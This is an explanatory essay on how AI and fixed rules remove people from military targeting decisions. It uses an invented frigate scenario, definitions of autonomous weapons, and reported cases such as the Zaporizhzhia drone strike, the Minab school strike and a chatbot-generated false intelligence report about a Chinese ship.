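# Taking people out of military decisions: AI, fixed responses and ambiguous situations

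## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Armed forces have long used machines for parts of fighting, such as tracking a target or steering a missile towards it. With artificial intelligence (AI), machines can also make choices once left to people, such as what counts as a target and when to respond to a threat. Military writers describe the role left for people by its place in a loop, the cycle in which a force senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision.

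### An aircraft approaches a warship

An invented case shows how these arrangements work. Two states are in a crisis but not at war, and a frigate from one is patrolling a strait near the other's coast. Its radar picks up an aircraft 90 kilometres away, flying straight towards the ship at 15 kilometres a minute with no identification signal. It could be an attacker, a patrol plane sent to provoke, or an airliner with a faulty transponder (the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity). The ship's orders allow it to fire at an aircraft that ignores radio warnings and comes within 30 kilometres. The crew has four minutes before the aircraft reaches that distance.

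Military planners divide an engagement into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses this sequence to identify where a weapon is autonomous. On the frigate, the first three steps amount to detection. Targeting covers both identifying the aircraft and choosing a response. Engaging means firing, and the question at that step is who can still call it off.

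| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and software | Radar and software | Radar and software |
| Identification | Software suggests a label; an officer accepts or rejects it | Software; an officer can overrule it if there is time | Software |
| Choice of response | The officer, perhaps from a list that software ranks | Software, following settings that people chose earlier | Software, following settings that people chose earlier |
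| Firing | Only after the officer approves this shot | Automatic, unless the officer intervenes | Automatic |
| Order to stop | The officer, by withholding approval | The officer, by noticing the error and acting before the launch | No one; the system stops when its own conditions for firing no longer hold |

Suppose the frigate receives a garbled radio message when the aircraft is 33 kilometres out, twelve seconds from crossing the line. The officer cannot tell whether it is the pilot answering the warning. If the officer hesitates, the ship holds its fire when the officer is in the loop and shoots when the officer is on it. With no one in either position, the message changes nothing unless the designers built the system to respond to such messages. A confused person with twelve seconds left may well do nothing, and the practical difference between being in the loop and being on it is what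 happens then.

Supervision is also useful only if the supervisor has time to act. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a category for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Some defensive weapons leave very little time for this. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop systems, even though they may permit human control, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. By that reasoning, the frigate's officer could be out of the loop in any fast attack, even if the manual describes the role as on the loop.

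If the frigate's software only labels the aircraft and ranks the possible responses, it is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers intelligence or proposes targets and actions for a person to approve. The person is then in the loop, though the software may have done much of the analysis. Software can also influence a decision without recommending a course of action. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that merges data from many sensors into one picture for commanders. An officer who sees the word "hostile" beside a radar track and approves the shot has decided to fire without personally identifying the aircraft.

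"Decide" means less when applied to software than to an officer. Lundgren and Wood argue that machines execute processes and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. People set up the process that the frigate's system executes at 30 kilometres, and they did so earlier, probably ashore, and without knowing about this aircraft.

### Rules, intent and escalation

The 30-kilometre line is part of the ship's rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how the military may use force. Subordinates also rely on the commander's intent, which sets out the purpose and limits of an operation, to handle cases their orders did not foresee. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, describes the intent as a concise statement of the operation's "purpose, method and end state". The intent is part of mission command, a style of leadership with origins in the Prussian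 army, in which the superior explains what to achieve and trusts the subordinate to work out how. The same doctrine makes a stated intent a necessary condition for mission command, because without one subordinates have nothing to guide their initiative when their orders don't cover a situation.

For the frigate, the intent might be to keep the strait open and protect the ship while giving the other side no reason to start shooting. An officer who notices that the aircraft is flying along a commercial air route can let it pass inside 30 kilometres. This serves the commander's intent and breaks no rule, since the rule permits firing but doesn't require it. A system that has the 30-kilometre limit but no representation of the intent would treat the permission as an instruction. The Department of Defense directive also distinguishes between rules and intent. It defines an "unintended engagement"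 as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would each allow.

Hepworth and colleagues want people to move further towards setting intent. They argue that the popular demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them, and that as machines improve, the human role should shift from control to command. The proposal is attractive to armed forces that already use mission command. But it treats the machine as something like a subordinate, and subordinates are valuable because they can apply a purpose to a case that nobody planned for. When Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, their answer for several is both yes and no, depending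 on the context.

A mistake over one aircraft can cause escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. If the frigate destroys a patrol plane, the other state's government will have to guess whether the shot was policy or an accident, and it may attack the frigate even if the captain only wanted to protect the crew.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

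Most of the debate about autonomous weapons relies on two definitions. The Department of Defense defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines them as weapons that can "select and apply force to targets without further human intervention". The committee also explains that sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with a target profile that people defined in advance.

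Lundgren and Wood group the two together as one "standard view", which is fair for most weapons, though the two differ in borderline cases. The frigate's missile system satisfies both, whether its officer is on the loop or out of it.

"Engage" is broader than "apply force". Lundgren and Wood point out that a chatbot which picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda could be said to select and engage targets. It would be odd to say that it applies force to them. The Pentagon's policy is narrower than its definition suggests, and would not cover the chatbot, because its directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The directive also excludes mines, although a mine works without an operator once it is in the ground, and Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the old weapons that the standard view covers.

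The two texts also differ on whether the intervention must come from an operator or can come from any human. The 2012 version of the American directive used the term "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that its successor dropped the word "human". The omission seems to matter little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

The distinction depends mostly on the word "select", which the American glossary defines. If an operator picks one aircraft, or one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and the weapon attacks only those, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator picks a model of aircraft and leaves the weapon to find examples, the weapon does the selecting and is autonomous. The Red Cross's concept of a target profile is similar in effect, since someone who activates a weapon on a general profile may not know which object it will strike,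 or when.

Neither definition is settled. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so newer wording may have replaced the 2023 text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group adopted a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, as combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the group also affirmed the need for human control and judgement. In November states gave themselves two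 years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### What the person actually chooses

The word "loop" is used even more loosely. *Warfare* uses "on the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, such as a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to fire but only at a target a person has chosen. In the American directive, by contrast, a weapon that chooses its own targets under supervision is autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote and criticise, allows an autonomous weapon to operate with a person in, on or out of the loop. Outlook India notes that the three terms are not agreed legal categories.

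Official statements are similarly imprecise. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts present systems, where a human in the loop "initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That could describe many different arrangements, depending on which decisions count as critical.

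A more informative question is what the person chose, and how long before the weapon struck. The narrowest choice is a single target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the operator of one of its newer interceptor drones selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies itself and only has to keep tracking the right object. But some homing missiles look for their target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous because it assumes that, with good tactics, only the chosen targets are likely to be in view when the seeker switches on. If a ferry sails into view before then, the missile may hit it even though the operator chose a different target.

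A person may instead choose a type of target, such as incoming missiles or a certain model of tank. The machine then has to determine whether each object is of that type, and no person decides whether to attack a particular tank at that moment, even if it is next to a hospital.

When a person chooses only an area, the machine decides more. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object inside a boundary. Whoever switches it on has in effect approved firing at anything that moves there until someone switches it off. A strike in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have been an example. According to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarises, Russian operators directed a drone towards a petrol station, and the drone's image-recognition software then chose the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. Three civilians died. The evidence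 comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the account is right, saying that the strike had a "human in the loop" would hide the fact that software chose the target.

At the far end, a person might choose only the mission. If the order were to keep the strait open, the frigate's system would have to decide whether to use force at all. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so the defence ministry could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition was so demanding for this reason. The ministry has since relaxed it.

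In every one of these cases an official could truthfully say that a human made a decision. Lundgren and Wood therefore want people to state which functions of a weapon run without human input. They find a machine that tracks a target identified by a person much less troubling than one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person. Stating the functions works well for a single weapon but is harder for a network. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes linked sensors, analytical software and launchers in which the parts that spot, validate and attack a target may change with the circumstances. If the frigate fired on a target that a distant drone had tracked and software ashore had classified, it would be hard to say in advance at which step the officer should be involved.

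The frigate's four minutes raise three questions. Radar and guided missiles had already taken over much of the work, so why would AI push the officer further out of the decision than they did? How can a system fire at exactly the distance its designers specified, without malfunctioning, and destroy an airliner that the captain desperately wanted to spare? And what is lost in a crisis when the response to an approaching aircraft is the same whether the pilot is attacking or off course, and nobody on board has time to warn again, turn the ship away or wait?

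## How AI takes the decision away from people further than earlier automation did

Radar found the aircraft long before a lookout on the frigate could have, and the ship's missiles could have steered themselves to it, but neither was involved in deciding whether the aircraft was a target. Software that recognises objects is involved in that decision. A comparison of three weapons shows how much of this is new.

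### Three weapons and what each leaves to a person

A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its crew after launch. A soldier sees a tank, judges that it belongs to the enemy, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. In flight, the missile compares the signal from its seeker with the object the soldier marked and corrects its course. It may miss or follow a decoy, but it never has to tell a tank from a tractor or decide whether this tank is worth destroying. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American journal of military affairs, uses this as its example of a munition that carries out a human decision without making any of its own.

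An automatic air defence system follows a more general instruction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, describes the version on US Navy warships. The crew switches on the automatic mode when missiles may arrive too fast, or from too many directions, for people to respond. The system then detects each threat and shoots it down by itself.

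People set the system's operating limits, which are the area, period, target types and conditions in which it may act by itself, but nobody on board picks out a particular missile. For air defence these limits are narrow. Radar measures an object's speed and course directly, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of sound. The crew can also leave the automatic mode off when friendly aircraft are nearby. The limits therefore replace much of an officer's judgement, but not all of it: in 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries fired on their own side.

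The third weapon is a drone sent to find military trucks in a town. Before the flight, engineers train a model on thousands of images until it can recognise categories. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples. A planner selects a category and a district. Once the drone is there, the software labels what the camera picks up, and the drone attacks when an object matches the chosen category closely enough.

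A planner who sends a drone to attack trucks on a street has chosen a kind of target and a place, whereas a soldier who fires a missile at a tank has looked at that tank. An air-defence crew can at least read the rule their system will apply, which might be a speed and a distance. No one can read the drone's rule for what a truck looks like, because training produced it from examples, and engineers can only learn how it behaves by testing it on more pictures. The street may also contain delivery vans, ambulances and people who weren't there when the planner chose it.

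### Older weapons that chose their own targets

Armed forces used weapons that select their own targets long before anyone trained an image-recognition model. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. The Phalanx gun finds and fires at incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the last century, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. In each case a person chooses the place, the time and the trigger, but not the specific target. One argument from these precedents is that people who accept Harpy can hardly object to a drone that does the same thing with a better sensor.

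This is historically accurate, and some accounts of military AI underplay it. A War on the Rocks essay argues that with earlier technology "a human had already decided what to hit", but then has to make an exception for automated air defence. Scharre describes a gradual process and compares it to cars, which gained cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking one at a time. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also treats military AI as a continuation of decades of computerisation.

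Older weapons relied on crude triggers, which were tolerable only in certain places. Harpy, which homes in on air-defence radars, can search a wide area with little risk of hitting a bus, because very little else emits similar signals. A child can set off an anti-personnel mine as easily as a soldier can, which is a large part of why most states have banned such mines. Where soldiers and civilians mixed, a weapon with a crude trigger was usually either useless or plainly indiscriminate.

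Image recognition removes much of that restriction. A commander can now send a weapon after things that emit nothing and look much like their surroundings, such as a parked lorry, a fuel tank or a man with a rifle. This differs from Harpy only in degree, but by enough to make automatic attack possible in city streets as well as on the open sea. AI is also used earlier in the process. Software now helps headquarters draw up their target lists, which mines and Phalanx guns never did.

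### The pressure to leave people out

The usual argument for removing people is that they are slow. Robert Work, when he was US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Chinese scholars call the end point of such a race a "battlefield singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar", meaning fighting so fast that people can't keep up and have to hand control to machines.

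According to CNAS, competition could push armed forces to this point even if none of them wants to reach it. Each would speed up because it expected the others to, and a widespread belief that war was heading that way might be enough to start the process. The paper applies the same reasoning to software that only advises, presumably because a staff that stops to question its software will act later than one that doesn't. Scharre thinks the full version might take several decades to arrive. In his experience, senior American officers want people to stay in control, but he expects what works on the battlefield to decide whether they do.

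Work's question assumes that a fast bad decision can beat a slow good one. That is often true for a ship with a missile seconds away, but much less obvious when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some evidence on this. American forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir, to help select targets. O'Connor counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

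One unfinished war isn't enough to show that fast targeting was useless. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the military's case that rapidly selecting and reselecting targets disabled Iranian forces and kept them from rebuilding. The war might have gone worse for the United States without it. Still, fast targeting can help a commander in every engagement without bringing the war closer to an end.

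Jamming gives armed forces a different reason to remove people from decisions. A drone pilot needs a radio link, and in Ukraine both sides try to break it. Once the link fails, the pilot can neither approve an attack nor call one off. Outlook India describes one remedy, equipping the drone with cameras and visual recognition so it can navigate without radio or satellite signals. This solves the navigation problem without making the drone an autonomous weapon.

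Like Ukraine's newer interceptors, many drones on both sides still leave the choice of target to the operator, and AI steers only for the "last mile", according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. This fails when the operator has to choose before the drone is close enough to see anything. If the link will be dead by the time the drone arrives, the operator can send it to a known object, give up the attack, or let the software choose a target on arrival. Jamming makes the last option tempting but not necessary, since fixed targets such as fuel depots have known positions.

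The number of possible targets has also grown. Klare describes how Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. Commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system also suggests which unit should strike and with what weapon. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare cites White House figures showing that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

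War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes that decisions are made one at a time and that all the thinking happens on the day. In practice, many officers work in parallel, and staff prepare fixed targets long before a war. But there is still a shortage of reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a moribund career field and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A computer can add targets to a list with little effort, but each one takes up more of a trained person's time.

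### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may show what happens when the operator leaves the final choice to software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* identifies the aircraft as a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia produces in large numbers. On its way to the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

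Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was in control. The drone flew in a group of about six, and air-defence officers detected no radio traffic from any of them. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but they had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The module's memory was unencrypted, so specialists could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to navigate, and code that listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

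The missing antenna proves little, because a drone without one might be following a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita notes. The code is much better evidence, because a drone on a preset route wouldn't need a list of objects to attack. But the code can only establish what the drone was able to do, not what the software selected in the last seconds of this flight, and the investigators describe the propane tanks as the probable target.

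The accounts also differ on where the computers came from. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, investigators inferred the fatal drone's equipment from similar aircraft. All these outlets rely on the same New York Times investigation, so their agreement on other points adds little evidence.

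Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is often quoted as calling this the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she says this would be the first such case if the findings are confirmed. Nvidia has confirmed only that the photographed module is its product. Russia seems likely to have drones that choose their own targets, but it is somewhat less certain that one of them killed these three people.

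Even on the investigators' account, the software's error was failing to steer round a building on the way to something it may have recognised correctly, not mistaking anyone for a target. A human pilot could have made the same error, and people in Russia chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station beside a block of flats. But the operators gave up the chance to see the approach and turn the drone away.

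Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine, too, had recently tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024.

### Approval without much judgement

A person can also have the final say yet contribute very little to the decision. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who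 knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the error rate in a military headquarters. The pattern it found is still a concern for armed forces, because rapid adoption produces many people who know a little about AI. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* cites a Pentagon figure that more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months.

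Bias also matters less if nobody has time to form a view. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used early in the Gaza war to flag suspected Hamas members. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the investigation also reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that there was evidence the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, an officer who approved 100 names without further checks would approve about ten by mistake.

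When the story appeared, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India, its general position is that people carry out every step, with analysts finding the targets, authorised officers approving them and commanders choosing whether to attack. Most of that could be true even if the magazine's account is accurate. An authorised officer may well have approved every name, and the dispute is over what the officer did before approving it. An officer can notice in twenty seconds that a name belongs to a woman, but would need far longer to find out whether a man belongs to Hamas.

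Software can narrow a decision before anyone is asked to approve it. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which the system determines which options a commander gets to consider. Suppose Maven ranks fifty missile batteries and an officer rejects three after careful thought. The officer has judged those three well but has probably not asked what the fifty-first entry was, or whether missile batteries were the right targets that day, and more time per target wouldn't help with this.

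### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American inquiry found the United States responsible. The US military has not officially acknowledged this, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

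Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gives a death toll of at least 168, Klare gives more than 170, and Keating gives more than 150, most of them children. The Decoder's figure of about 120 counts only the children.

Accounts broadly agree that the underlying error was in the American target database, which still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times in the following years and nobody corrected the record.

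AI's role in the strike is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had built up over decades. They said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that this one was fixed. Klare notes that officials who spoke to the New York Times also blamed "human error in wartime".

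In Klare's own summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment, by contrast, the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon inquiry, in which the causes include compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as well as the outdated intelligence.

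These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have taken an old entry from the database and ranked it for the first day's strikes, in which case the school would have been on both lists. But AI's role in the strike is unproven. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, and no public evidence shows that AI chose the school or that a slower process would have spared it.

The part people played is clearer. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's sources. Unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt a record that listed the site as military, and their approval repeated its mistake. They might have found the mistake with an internet search, since the school appeared in public sources. The American process also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff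 check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Supporters of AI targeting can therefore cite Minab as evidence for their position. Albergotti argues that software can compare far more images and documents than a tired analyst can, and would have been unlikely to make this error. The military seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. By September 2026 Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's, lists dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and automatic checks on what a building is used for. Keating adds that Palantir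 changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

These changes address the error and are probably improvements, but some defence officials and experts warn in private that the chance of another Minab remains high. One reason for caution is that the military had a warning about the school in 2019 that never reached anyone who was choosing targets. An automatic check can produce many more warnings, but a reviewer who handles several hundred targets a day has to read them.

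### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026 the American military came close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters in Hawaii responded to CNN's request for comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

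According to these sources, the episode began with intelligence from the headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly reported that the ship held components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it across the military.

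The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Once the chatbot's answer was formatted as an ordinary report, it no longer looked like a chatbot's, so readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from other reports, and commanders took it as accurate. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

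The United States was then at war with Iran, officially to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, so intercepting such a cargo would have been urgent. The military planned an interception based on the report, which one source told CNN "almost started a war". Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had generated its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

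That last judgement is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, or with something much worse. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

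Still, people could stop the operation because they had time and could check the claim behind it. A cargo ship is slow, and a boarding takes time to prepare. Aircrews, boarding teams and planners all had to act before anyone could touch the vessel, which gave officials hours or perhaps days to reconsider. The claim concerned a particular cargo on a particular ship, so someone could go back to the intelligence and see that it did not support the conclusion. The frigate's officer, with a garbled message and twelve seconds, would have had neither advantage. In Minab there was time, but the record that reviewers consulted contained the error.

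The ship incident does not prove that human review works, because the same human process had already accepted the report, distributed it and launched aircraft in response. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a closer examination shortly before the operation, but no account explains what prompted it. The examination may have been a routine step, or it may have happened only because a sceptical officer was on duty.

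CNN's sources give some reason to fear the second. They described comparable AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and younger analysts who trust the tools too readily. Different parts of the government use different systems under different safety standards, and there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* quotes a source familiar with the current rules for AI in targeting, who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

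## How a system that works as designed can act against a commander's intent

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre describe a problem that arises when the machine makes no error. An autonomous system may do something that is "not a malfunction", because its programming called for it, but that the commander would not have wanted from a person in its place. This differs from the cases of the Chinese ship and the school in Minab, where the chatbot's report and the database entry were false.

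Horowitz and Scharre give "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" as an example of an order that people can follow. Its two halves are in tension, and it leaves open how much risk of war a strip of water is worth. An officer can still follow it because she has a fair idea of what her government would regret. She might shadow an intruder for a day, block its path and protest over the radio, all without firing. A machine that runs on fixed rules, like the frigate's, needs a distance or a time limit instead. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that commanders who send autonomous systems into a crisis limit their own options, because the systems will take their pre-specified actions even if the commanders would rather they didn't.

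The paper also claims that even the most advanced AI of its day could not understand broad guidance of this kind. Language models that interpret orders given in words have since made that claim doubtful for AI in general, but it is still true of weapons that run on fixed rules.

### Three ways to hit the wrong vessel

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed patrol boat to guard waters that two states claim. The boat must fire at the engine to disable any vessel that enters the zone, ignores a radio call for 60 seconds and comes within 500 metres. One night it fires on a vessel that the boat's commander would have spared, and an inquiry looks for the cause.

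The cause may be a breakdown, such as salt water in the receiver that kept the boat from picking up the other crew's answer. It may be a misidentification, in which the boat's radar confused two vessels that crossed paths and the boat fired at the one that had answered. Or the boat may have correctly executed an instruction that didn't fit the situation. The vessel was fishing, but it was in the zone, 400 metres away, and its crew was silent for a full minute.

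A technician can replace a faulty receiver, and engineers can improve how the radar separates two vessels. When the instruction doesn't fit the situation, the inquiry will find from the logs that every component worked, and better sensors would only have established the same facts with more certainty. Wood and Rebera (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They describe software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and point out that a targeting system may also correctly identify enemy combatants as legitimate targets but miss moral reasons to hold back.

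The people who wrote the rule made a misjudgement when they treated silence and closeness as signs of hostility. The boat applied their rule but has no concept of hostility, so it did not misidentify the fishing vessel as hostile.

### Four vessels and one rule

Suppose the patrol boat's commander intends, as in Horowitz and Scharre's example, to defend the claim without starting a war. Four vessels enter the zone on different nights, and none answers the radio.

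| Vessel | What is going on | What the boat does | What the commander wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | The radio is broken and the crew is following fish | Fires at the engine | A warning by light or loudspeaker, then an escort out |
| Ship in distress | The power has failed and the ship is drifting | Fires at an engine that has already stopped | A rescue |
| Rival coast guard ship | The captain hears the call and ignores it to test the other side's resolve, while the two governments hold peace talks | Fires at the engine | Shadowing, filming and a diplomatic protest |
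| Attacker | The crew means to ram the patrol boat with explosives | Fires at the engine | The same, and preferably sooner |

All four vessels meet the three conditions, so the boat treats them alike. They are silent for different reasons, but the rule doesn't take those reasons into account. Whether a navy could tolerate this depends on where the boat operates. Around a naval base in wartime, where a silent boat at night is probably an attacker, a commander might accept the rule even if it occasionally killed innocent people. In a disputed fishing ground, the boat would mostly shoot at fishermen.

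The coast guard ship is the clearest case in which better identification would not solve the problem. The boat could recognise the ship, read its name and detect that its captain had heard the warning, but this would confirm that he was defying it. The commander might have wanted the boat to fire a month earlier, before the talks, but her wishes changed with the politics while the rule stayed the same.

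The commander could change the system's rule by radio, unless the link was down. CNAS notes that leaders who agree to stop fighting may be unable to recall autonomous systems that are out of contact. CNAS acknowledges that this problem is old. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled too slowly.

The rule can also fail against a real attacker. At 40 knots, an attack boat covers more than 1,200 metres in the 60 seconds that the patrol boat has to wait, so it may arrive before the rule permits a shot. Or its crew could answer the radio, report engine trouble and ask for ten minutes. An experienced officer would be suspicious, but the reply stops the patrol boat from firing. Once the other side learns the rule, attackers are the people most likely to give a response that prevents a shot.

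### From the intent to the shot

The patrol boat can end up with this rule even if nobody is careless. The commander leaves much of her intent unstated, such as that sailors should rescue people who are drowning. Her staff turns the intent into a written order to keep unauthorised vessels out of the zone, use minimum force and avoid provocation. The order omits her reasons and doesn't specify which half of the intent takes priority when the two conflict. These omissions would matter little to a human crew, who follow the news, can call headquarters with questions and know that navies rescue drowning people.

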